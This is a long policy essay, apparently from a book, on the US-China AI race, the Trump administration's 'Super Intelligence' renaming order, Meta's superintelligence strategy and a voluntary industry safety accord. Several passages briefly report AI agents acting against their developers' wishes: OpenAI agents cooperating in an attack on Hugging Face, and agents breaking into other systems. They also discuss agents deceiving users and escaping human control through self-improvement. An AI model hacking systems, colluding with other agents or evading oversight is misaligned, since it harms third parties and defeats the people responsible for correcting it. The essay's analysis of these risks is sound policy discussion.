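On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an order that also invoked the Manhattan Project. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, says America is in a race for dominance in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the project. It launched the Genesis Mission, which requires the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, train models on the data, and use AI agents to test hypotheses in areas such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

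This is a plan to use AI for science. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, or tell anyone to build either. It also provides no money, since only Congress can do that, and several of its instructions apply only "subject to available appropriations". The commission had asked for a funded race to build AI that would surpass every human mind, and Trump used its historical comparison for a much more ordinary programme.

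The White House has since changed its wording again. Its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* now says that America is in a race for Super Intelligence (SI) and calls the Genesis Mission an "SI-for-Science initiative". The site links that phrase to the same 2025 order, though a reader who knew Bostrom's definition might think the government had adopted the commission's plan. The site also claims that whoever builds the largest SI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. This closely follows a sentence in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". That wording describes competition for customers, in which second place can be quite profitable. Trump's own claim that whoever wins SI wins is much closer to Aschenbrenner's view.

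American officials began talking about an AI race without reference to superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls that in 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, was already urging technology companies to help the military because of China. Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a larger Pentagon budget for AI, and both won lucrative contracts there. Scale AI's Alexandr Wang told a congressional subcommittee that the winner would be the country that integrates new technology into war-fighting most rapidly and effectively. His claim is about using AI well, and it could be true even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

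### A race with invented numbers

A hypothetical example shows how much the case for racing depends on control. Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. If people keep control of the AI, coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. When both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first, so each gets 60 on average. If people lose control, both get minus 200.

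If control is certain, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the country gets 100 by racing and 60 by holding back. If the rival races, the country gets 60 by racing and 20 by holding back.

Now suppose that control holds with probability 0.98 if both hold back, 0.8 if one races and 0.7 if both race. When both hold back, each gets 0.98 × 60 − 0.02 × 200, or 54.8. The same method gives the other results.

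| Our choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, control certain | 60 | 20 |
| Race, control certain | 100 | 60 |
| Hold back, control uncertain | 54.8 | −24 |
| Race, control uncertain | 40 | −18 |

Our best choice now is to do what the rival does. If it holds back, we get 54.8 by holding back and 40 by racing. If it races, we get minus 18 by racing and slightly less, minus 24, by holding back. The countries could settle into both holding back or both racing, and each would much prefer that both hold back. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if we think the rival has more than about a 29% chance of holding back too.

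The two halves of the table have the same payoffs and differ only in the belief about control. Two officials who agree completely about China could therefore disagree about whether to race because only one of them thinks alignment is nearly solved.

Aschenbrenner could object that second place should be worth a large negative number, not 20, if losing means living permanently under another country's dictatorship. If it is worth minus 100, racing is again better whatever the rival does, even with the same risk of losing control. Against a restrained rival, a country gets 40 by racing and minus 4 by holding back. Against a racing rival, it gets minus 60 by racing and minus 120 by holding back. With these probabilities, racing is better in both cases once second place is worth less than about minus 10, so it can be the better choice despite a serious risk of losing control, even if defeat is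 far less bad than that loss. Much therefore depends on whether coming second would do a country real harm or just bring it a smaller prize.

### How close China is, and what a lead is worth

The evidence mostly supports the premise that China is close. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that, on a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. These figures predate the newest models, and users' votes are a poor measure of how well models do the hardest work, but they suggest a lead of months rather than years.

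A seven-month lead makes the race look urgent, but it also weakens Aschenbrenner's safety argument by making the safety benefit of winning look small. He wanted a lead of about two years so that America would have time to stop and check its systems, and he thought two months would leave no margin. Seven months might cover the six-month stop he mentions, with almost nothing left over.

Leads are also hard to keep. In the autumn of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. Some of these open models were American, which is partly why this lag is shorter than China's. If that pattern continued, a company's breakthrough in January would be freely available by about April. Being first would then be only a temporary advantage, unless the leader used those months to do something irreversible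 or AI began to improve itself so fast that three months became an enormous gap.

The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 but did not use it to dominate the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, and Truman was reluctant to use them again. Superintelligence might produce weapons that are easier to use, but the United States would still have to manufacture and test them, and a president would have to be willing to attack a nuclear power on an AI's advice.

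Sebastian Mallaby suggests on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast that the race may depend less on which country builds the smartest model first than on which puts AI to work across its economy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has similarly argued that the United States overtook Britain in the decades before the First World War because it trained enough engineers to spread new machinery, such as electric motors, through its whole economy. That took decades, and a superintelligence might spread itself much faster, so both arguments apply better to the AI of 2026 than to the superintelligence Bostrom describes.

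In *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), an episode of Douthat's podcast, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says it is hard to call the competition a race because the United States and China have different goals for AI. He says China is short of chips but strong in energy and in putting AI to use. China's strength in energy supports Aschenbrenner's point about electricity, but its chip shortage has lasted longer than he expected.

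### Whether China would hold back too

The best reply from people who favour racing is that restraint works only if both sides practise it. They usually argue that China won't slow down if America does, an idea that Alvin Wang Graylin, a former executive at the electronics company HTC, calls "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He may be right about China's present intentions, but intentions can change, and an American president would want more than an assurance.

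There is some historical support for those who favour racing. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran the world's largest biological weapons programme. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did include inspections, and the two superpowers destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. That treaty lasted about thirty years before it collapsed.

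*FP! Week In Review #41*, from an American newsletter that favours faster technological progress, dismisses *AI 2040* because it considers a US-China deal to delay superintelligence an absurd premise. Aschenbrenner gives a better reason to doubt such a deal. He notes that cutting nuclear arsenals was fairly safe in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few more would have gained little. If a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a country that cheated on the deal would gain a decisive advantage.

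This is a serious objection, but it assumes that a lead of several months is decisive, and so far such leads haven't been. America's speed also affects how fast China moves. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training its models on the output of OpenAI's models, and Aschenbrenner himself thinks that China's quickest route to AGI is to steal it from American laboratories. If so, a fast laboratory with poor security helps both countries, and slowing it down would slow China too.

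Inspectors could probably find the largest data centres, which use as much electricity as a city. Better algorithms are much easier to hide. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could explain the most important ones in an hour's phone call, so inspectors who only counted chips would miss them. They would also need to see what researchers are doing inside the laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised that kind of access to outside evaluators, but admitting Chinese inspectors would be much harder than admitting a friendly non-profit.

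## Meta's personal superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, treats superintelligence as a consumer product that billions of people will use every day. Unlike Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to decide wars, Zuckerberg expects it to make people better friends.

### The memo of July 2025

Zuckerberg set out the idea on 30 July 2025 in a short memo, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". In his vision, everyone would have their own superintelligence, which would know them deeply and help them reach their goals, make things, have adventures and become the person they wanted to be. People would mostly use it through devices such as glasses, which can see and hear what the wearer sees and hears.

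Zuckerberg didn't define superintelligence or say how much smarter than a person it would be. Much of his list doesn't need anything like Bostrom's version, since an assistant of ordinary intelligence with a good memory could remind you of a friend's birthday and suggest a present. In *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, Goldman (2025) asked why the pitch felt so underwhelming compared with the money behind it.

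Zuckerberg was clearer that the user would direct the superintelligence. He said others in the industry, whom he did not name, wanted to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work, leaving humanity to live "on a dole of its output". The contrast is a little unfair to OpenAI, whose ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of individual users. It also blurs two meanings of "central", since a user may decide what the assistant does each day while Meta owns the computers, sets the price and can change the model overnight.

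### What Meta bought

In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. On 30 June Zuckerberg put all of Meta's AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer. Zuckerberg promised to do "what it takes for Meta to lead the way" in an internal memo that Fortune (2025) obtained. Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg sees 'the beginning of a new era' for humanity* lists recruits from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and mentions reports of signing bonuses as high as $100 million. The *New York Times* later reported that one 24-year-old researcher had accepted about $250 million over four years.

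Meta's capital spending rose from $28 billion in 2023 (Fortune, 2025) to about $72 billion in 2025, and in April 2026 the company forecast $125 billion to $145 billion for the year. Superintelligence can't account for all of this, because Meta also needs computers to choose which posts and advertisements people see. In October 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that he wanted enough computing capacity in case the most optimistic forecasts of superintelligence were right, and that if it took longer, Meta would use the extra computers in its existing business. Meta's shares fell 11% the next day.

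Meta also changed its position on open models. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued at length that open models were safer, as well as better for Meta. A year later, in the superintelligence memo, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, read this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to cut back on open releases. Meta did so in April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's division, as a closed model. That August Zuckerberg promised to resume releasing "some" open models soon.

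In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg gave safety as the reason for caution about releasing Meta's models openly. But Meta had also just started spending far more on its models, and giving an expensive model away helps competitors. When Meta promised to resume open releases, it didn't say which safety concerns it had resolved, so the commercial explanation seems at least as good.

### Safety through a balance of power

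Zuckerberg's longest statement on the subject is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published on 10 August 2026. In it he turned to cures for diseases, new businesses and an agent that works day and night, though he also said that his own agent plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. He described superintelligence as "beyond human capacity", which is closer to the usual meaning than anything in the memo.

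He also argued that the safest course is to give everyone their own superintelligence, because people disagree about what is good and no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone. In his example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everybody had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Altman had made a similar argument for distributing many AIs among many people when he launched OpenAI in 2015.

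The lawyer example works well because the two sides' advantages roughly cancel out in court and a judge keeps order. Biology is a harder case because defenders need more than software. If one person designs a dangerous virus, a million people with equally good software may be able to design a vaccine, but someone still has to manufacture and administer it. Zuckerberg concedes that history offers little guidance here, and proposes tighter control of physical materials and faster approval of treatments.

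Recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion, is a harder problem for the theory. Zuckerberg thinks any laboratory that doesn't use it will fall behind. He imagines a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. With 2% of the world's AI computers, such a system would have the equivalent of 200 units of computing power, against 98 for everyone else. He recognizes this problem and proposes that companies build enough computers to keep up in self-improvement while using a large majority of them for people's own goals. But in this example 98% of the computers are already working for people, and they are still outmatched. His plan works only if several laboratories reach self-improvement at about the same time, or if the improvements reach everybody's agents quickly.

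He also argues that once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, alignment with individuals will by definition be solved, because nobody would trust an agent that acted against them. But people can be wrong about what to trust. A user can check whether an agent booked the right train, but that doesn't show what the agent would do if it were far cleverer than the user and had a reason to deceive them.

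One proposal would limit Zuckerberg's power by having Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for new models and check each release against them. However, Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors.

### The delay, and the case against a joint slowdown

On 15 September, three days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Zuckerberg replied that each laboratory already had the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) quotes him as saying that Meta had delayed Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking anyone else to wait. He argued that users would reject agents that ignored their instructions and that companies would be liable for the harm their systems caused. He also backed independent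 evaluators and said that Meta had committed most of its computing power to products that serve people.

Customers and courts give companies a reason to fix faults that customers notice. They give much weaker protection against harm to outsiders, and almost none against a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay. Customers also can't reject a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research.

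The delay is some evidence that Meta will accept a later release for the sake of safety. It is also in tension with Zuckerberg's warning in the August essay that a policy delaying American models by even a month could endanger America's lead. He could respond that Meta knew its model in a way a regulator would not. In March, though, the *New York Times* had reported that Meta was postponing a model code-named Avocado because it trailed rivals in internal tests. That may have been a separate delay, but any company with a late product has a reason to attribute the delay to caution.

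### Wang's essay

On 22 November Wang posted an essay on X that is much gloomier than anything Zuckerberg has published. It begins with the Riemann hypothesis, which he considers perhaps the hardest problem people have ever devised. Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, calls the atomic bomb "a homework problem" by comparison. He argues that if AI can help prove the hypothesis, it has enough raw intelligence for almost any other field, including AI research, which he considers much easier. He regards the remaining gaps, such as experimentation, as practical.

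As a precedent, Wang cites OpenAI's o3 model, which began to solve the hardest problems in an American school mathematics competition in December 2024. Those problems were harder than most engineers' daily work, yet models weren't much use as engineers until developers spent about two more years filling in the practical gaps. He expects the same to happen elsewhere, after which AI would automate its own improvement. In the passages that TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reproduces, he finds it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement, or of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field.

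The proof Wang relies on looks sounder than when the claim first appeared. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* says the proof has passed several computer checks, and cites a *Scientific American* report that independent mathematicians think it almost certainly valid. But a mathematician produced it with Claude, so it doesn't show what Claude could do alone. Wang also assumes that anyone who can do the hardest intellectual tasks can do the rest, yet many brilliant mathematicians would make poor diplomats. And "experimentation", which he lists among the remaining gaps, is a large one, since a drug trial can take years however clever its designer is. His argument is strongest for AI research, where many experiments run on computers.

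He then criticises what he calls a "lazy" belief in the industry that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe. He wants the whole industry to leave its "default path" but, as The Free Press Journal points out, doesn't say whether Meta is on it.

### Whether the two men agree

They agree that AI should give people more power over their own lives, and both fear a single system that improves itself beyond anyone's reach. The day after his essay, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces, Wang praised Zuckerberg for delaying Muse and for asking all laboratories to use most of their computing power for customers. He added that leaders of other laboratories had already said much of what he had said.

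They disagree about what would keep people in control. If Wang is right that nobody could control a system a thousand times more capable than a person, giving everyone such a system would leave billions of people unable to control their own agents. Zuckerberg answers that the agents would check one another. That would protect people only if most of the agents were loyal to their owners, and their loyalty is in doubt. Many OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and they cooperated. Zuckerberg could fairly reply that those agents came from one company, whereas he wants agents from several companies with different values.

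On the evidence of these texts, Zuckerberg and Wang share a conception of the product but not of its danger, and this difference also leads to different policies. If superintelligence becomes safer as more people have it, delay does harm, but if people probably can't control it beyond a certain point, somebody has to decide where to stop. Wang does not ask for a pause or a limit. But it is hard to see how a whole industry could take "meaningfully different actions" while each company follows its own judgement, as Zuckerberg recommends.

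### Microsoft, SoftBank and Alibaba

Suleyman set up Microsoft's superintelligence team in November 2025, days after a new agreement with OpenAI freed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own. His "humanist superintelligence" is meant to stay within limits, and he would often confine it to one domain, such as medicine. A system confined to medicine wouldn't be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, however good its diagnoses were, but its narrow scope makes it easier to control. Suleyman told Reuters that Microsoft would spend "a lot of money" but didn't give a figure. By June 2026 Microsoft had launched seven models of its own.

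In 2024 Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, defined artificial superintelligence as AI 10,000 times smarter than a human and predicted it for 2035. He estimated that the world would need to spend $9 trillion on data centres and chips to get there. By early 2026 SoftBank had committed more than $60 billion to OpenAI, and it is a partner in Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres. There is no unit for measuring Son's "10,000 times smarter" or Wang's "1,000 times", so nobody could detect even a tenfold error in either figure.

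In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described three stages of AI development. AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and in the final stage, which he calls artificial superintelligence, improves itself and surpasses them. He called AGI only the starting point. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years to AI and cloud computing, and Wu said it would spend more. Alibaba's shares rose about 9% in Hong Kong that day. His speech is a counterexample to the view that Chinese companies care only about putting today's AI to use.

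Each company's idea of superintelligence resembles its existing business. For Meta it is a personal assistant in a pair of glasses, for Microsoft a dependable professional tool, for SoftBank an investment of historic size, and for Alibaba a source of demand for cloud computing. This suggests that the business shaped the idea at least as much as the reverse. The companies can still be sincere, since executives naturally ask what a new technology would mean for their own firm.

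### A recruiting slogan or a research goal

*Narrative power in the AI era*, by the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, argues that the word "superintelligence" helped Meta justify its spending and recruit researchers, because building a superintelligence laboratory is a more inspiring goal than improving advertisements. The timing of Zuckerberg's memo is consistent with this view, since it came out hours before Meta reported its quarterly results, according to Windows Central's *Zuckerberg's latest AI pitch isn't about replacing you*.

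Even if "superintelligence" is a slogan, it does not seem to have worked reliably. Meta would probably not have needed to offer $100 million as well if the word were enough to attract researchers, and several of the new researchers left within weeks. Investors' reactions were also mixed, as Alibaba's shares rose after Wu's speech but Meta's fell in October 2025 when the cost became clearer.

The other reading is that superintelligence is a real goal that directs Meta's research. The company reorganised around it, and in October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division while sparing the new group that builds its largest models. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had long doubted that language models can reach human-level intelligence, left soon afterwards. These major changes to Meta's research fit this reading, though a company that simply wanted to catch up with ChatGPT might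 have made them too. Meta's best model still ranks below five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on one widely used index, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*.

Some Meta researchers have called self-improving AI "fraught with danger" and proposed that people and AI improve each other instead, according to Clark's description of their paper in *Import AI 437*. Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, thought the proposal sensible but perhaps hard to achieve. Eight months later Zuckerberg wrote that laboratories can't neglect self-improvement, so the paper doesn't seem to have determined company policy.

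Both readings can be true, because a goal that researchers believe in is also a good way to recruit them. Meta could help outsiders judge by publishing how it divides its computing power between advertising, customers' agents and self-improvement, and letting an auditor check the figures. It could also say in advance what test result would count as superintelligence. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, complains that nobody knows how to measure superintelligence. Without a measure, researchers can't tell whether they are getting closer to it.

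Zuckerberg defines alignment as helping people achieve their own goals, not Meta's. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its AI assistant in most countries to help choose the advertisements they see. Some users would like to spend less time on Instagram. A simpler test of Meta's personal superintelligence will be whether it helps them do that, even though Meta will lose advertising revenue when they do.

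## The United States renames AI and lets its makers police themselves

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after Zuckerberg rejected a joint slowdown, he and five other technology executives signed a safety accord with Donald Trump. The accord contains most of what the administration has asked AI companies to do about the risks of AI, and it leaves the work to the companies. On the same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence".

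### From "Extreme Intelligence" to an executive order

On 19 September Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose a new name for AI. IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'* lists the options as Superior Intelligence, Extreme Intelligence and Supreme Intelligence. On 22 September, the day of his speech to the United Nations General Assembly, he announced that he preferred a name not among them, "Super Intelligence". Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, reported that official documents would use it. He signed the order a week later, hours after hosting nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy.

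The three rejected names suggest that Trump was looking for an impressive adjective. Bostrom's word refers to a particular kind of machine that doesn't exist yet, and someone thinking of that machine would be unlikely to offer "Extreme" as an alternative. Trump may have picked up the word "superintelligence" from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, which had been advertising their work on it.

According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new name was meant to improve the public's view of a technology that many Americans blame for higher electricity prices and lost jobs. The name is an odd choice for that purpose, because a truck driver who fears that software will replace him has no reason to feel better when the software is called superintelligent.

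### The order, clause by clause

Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, has four sections. In the first, Trump credits American scientists with naming the field seventy years ago and claims that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" then. The claim about today's systems is doubtful. In August 1955, John McCarthy and three colleagues used the term "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a summer research project at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence", which is more than any system can do in 2026. They underestimated the difficulty, though, and hoped to make a significant advance in one summer.

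Section 1 then describes frontier systems as "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". It ends with the policy that the executive branch will use the new terms and "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old ones "in any applicable setting". Nobody has explained how this applies to a company that writes "AI" on a form. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, advises companies to think carefully about their wording in proposals and filings, though they may still want to use the old term when they cite a statute or an existing contract.

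Section 2 requires agencies to make the change in letters, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and anything else that isn't a statute. They don't have to alter old regulations, contracts or grants. An official writing a letter about an existing contract for AI software will therefore use the term "SI", even though the contract uses "AI".

Section 3 of the order says that, for now, "Super Intelligence" has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. That law covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This includes spam filters and programs that suggest what to watch next. The order justifies the new name by pointing to the most advanced systems in the world, but applies it to every system the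 law covers.

This approach is practical because agencies can swap one term for another without deciding which of their programs count as super. But the drafters evidently saw the mismatch, because section 3 gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition that "reflects the capabilities described in section 1".

If the new definition covers only frontier systems, the executive branch will have no approved word for a spam filter unless it goes back to calling it AI. If the definition also covers spam filters, it won't reflect the capabilities in section 1. Many laws rely on the present definition of AI, and Arnold & Porter note that a broader or narrower one could change which products those laws cover, though only Congress can make that change.

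The 60 days ran out on 28 November. The order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal, and no text appears to have become public by early December, so it is unclear whether the adviser delivered it.

Under Section 4, a standard closing section in executive orders, nobody can go to court to enforce the order. The order contains no penalties and places no duties on private companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter tells most of its readers that the order changes very little immediately.

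### Who says "SI"

Federal agencies complied quickly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards and tests, posted a notice that it was updating its communications. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, held a roundtable under the new name on 9 November. A week later the Food and Drug Administration began using the name and said the order put no new obligations on companies that send the agency information. On 27 November the Commerce Department used the name in a notice about an export programme.

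The Justice Department has a new Super Intelligence Task Force. The law firm Bracewell explains in *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) that the new task force will take over the work of the Artificial Intelligence Task Force the department announced in January, so officials have to use both names to describe it.

Usage is mixed outside the US government. Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), while Beijing kept "AI" in its own account of its talks with Washington.

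The new name can mislead readers, as a government statement of 2 December shows. Three cyber-security bodies, including the National Security Agency, said that American companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some current cryptography. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), a report for the payments industry, attributes the capabilities involved to "the latest super intelligence (SI) models". Readers who know the word from Bostrom could conclude that superintelligence already exists and is breaking codes. The agencies had concluded that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, though they wanted faster upgrades.

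Trump has become more insistent about the new name. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but mentioned no penalty. On 28 November he complained that the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial". Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reproduces that post, in which he claims of the new name that Paul Atkins, the SEC chairman, "will soon be making that term mandatory".

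The SEC has not confirmed this. A day later it had announced no formal change, according to IBTimes UK, and neither it nor the White House immediately gave Bloomberg any details. According to Bloomberg's report, which The Straits Times carried, the SEC could issue guidance, or its staff could question companies that use the old term in their filings. A binding rule would probably require a formal process, including a cost-benefit analysis, and companies might challenge it under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech.

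A rule for company filings still wouldn't apply to Bream, who isn't filing anything. It would also require listed companies to exaggerate, for example by describing a spam filter as Super Intelligence. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers for a similar exaggeration about their use of AI.

Many of the objections came from Trump's own side. The Fox News analyst Brit Hume defended Bream, and the former Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene posted the words "Artificial Intelligence" five times. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* quotes Billy Binion of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, who pointed out that conservatives had long accused progressives of policing language. Bream kept saying "AI" that Sunday and told her viewers that "the questions are still the same" whatever people called it.

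### The case for leaving AI companies alone

Trump's remarks about the danger of AI aren't very consistent. He has used the word "hoax" about it. In September, Axios reported his view that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In mid-October he told a rally in Bullhead City, Arizona, that the technology needs watching because it might become "too super", according to Kazpravda.kz's *Трамп высказался об использовании термина «сверхинтеллект»*. In November he said he didn't mind guardrails.

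His statements and his officials' decisions also contain a serious four-part argument against regulating AI companies.

Earlier warnings about AI did not come true. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later without any great harm. In 2023 laboratories ignored the open letter asking for a six-month pause, and their software improved. A president who had acted on every warning would have given up real benefits without preventing any great harm.

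Rules would also help China. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the new Force, told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. He thinks coming second would increase the risks from America's adversaries, including risks nobody has identified yet, and that a country in the lead can deal with them better.

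The companies have their own reasons to behave well because, as Zuckerberg argued, bad conduct would drive away customers and lead to lawsuits.

Finally, the police can trace people who misuse AI, and the courts can punish them under existing laws. In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into a computer. The Justice Department's task force is supposed to coordinate such cases. For most tools, the law likewise punishes the person who misuses them rather than the manufacturer.

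This position is reasonable for fraud, theft and ordinary hacking, but much less convincing for AI that acts against its developer's wishes. Investigators traced the July attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents, but nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack it, and the main American computer-crime law mostly punishes people who break in on purpose. Investigators could therefore identify the agents behind an attack and still have nobody to prosecute. If a future system did something far worse, a trial afterwards would not undo the harm.

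Past false alarms are also weak evidence that newer AI systems are safe. GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs, did no great harm, but agents have already broken into other companies' systems.

The argument about competition with China is stronger against some rules than others. A one-year ban on training would use up a seven-month lead, while a requirement to report security breaches to the government would give a company some extra paperwork. Someone who takes the race very seriously could still support the reporting requirement, and might even want it more, since a breach could be a Chinese spy stealing the model.

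The remark about a strong president has some merit. A president can act within hours when Congress would take months, and he answers to voters. But he has to know that something has gone wrong before he can act. Trump gave up one source of such warnings on the day he returned to office, when he revoked Biden's order, ending the duty to share safety-test results. Trump must also leave office in January 2029, whatever his successor is like.

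### Four layers of control

The one-page accord's full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, Trump signed it with six executives: Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg, Amodei, Huang for Nvidia, Brockman for OpenAI, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Other accounts name the same six people but call Musk's company SpaceXAI or SpaceX.

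Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists several executives who attended the meeting without signing, including Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. The accord says that "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" should adopt its controls, but Microsoft, which now trains its own models, hasn't promised to.

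The first of the four layers is the company's own controls, which should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during both training and use, in areas such as cyber-security, biology and chemical threats. The controls should also make sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which seems to be a response to the summer's incidents. The second layer is an internal team that checks that these controls work, and the third is an independent outside auditor that checks them again. The last is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they describe.

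Listed companies have much the same arrangement for their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But the outside auditor follows published accounting standards, and a public body inspects outside auditors. Congress created that body in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had approved misleading accounts.

AI companies have no equivalent so far. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a single way of testing, and leaves the signatories to work out standards at regular meetings. Until they do, the auditor has to judge whether a company's controls are "operating as intended" by the company's own account of what it intends. A laboratory that plans to check its agents for hacking once a month, and does so, could pass the audit even though an agent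 needs only an afternoon to hack a system.

The accord also includes no provision for slowing down AI development, although Amodei had published his call to pace frontier development less than three weeks before he signed. A company could adopt all four layers and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Unlike the Constitution, which courts enforce, the accord adds no legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time".

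The best defence of the accord is that even a voluntary public promise has some legal force. Arnold & Porter explain that regulators or private parties could sue a company for deceptive practices if it broke its commitments, and that the SEC could act if a listed company misled investors about them. Customers could write the four layers into their contracts, and courts might come to treat them as the normal standard of care, even for companies that never signed the accord. All of this is plausible, but it depends on someone outside the company finding out about the breach, and the reports go to the company's own board.

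Some of the accord's promises aren't new. Seven companies, including four of the six that signed in 2026, promised Biden in July 2023 to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts. Amodei and Altman had also promised earlier in September to let in outside evaluators. The accord probably adds more new commitments for companies that hadn't already made such promises.

It now has dates. Members of the Force met the six companies on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of what they agreed.

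| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | By |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting them in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

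Four months from signature to a working system would be quick. The first real evidence will be the choice of auditors at the end of December, because few organisations can test a frontier model and nearly all of them depend on the laboratories for access or income.

### The Super Intelligence Force

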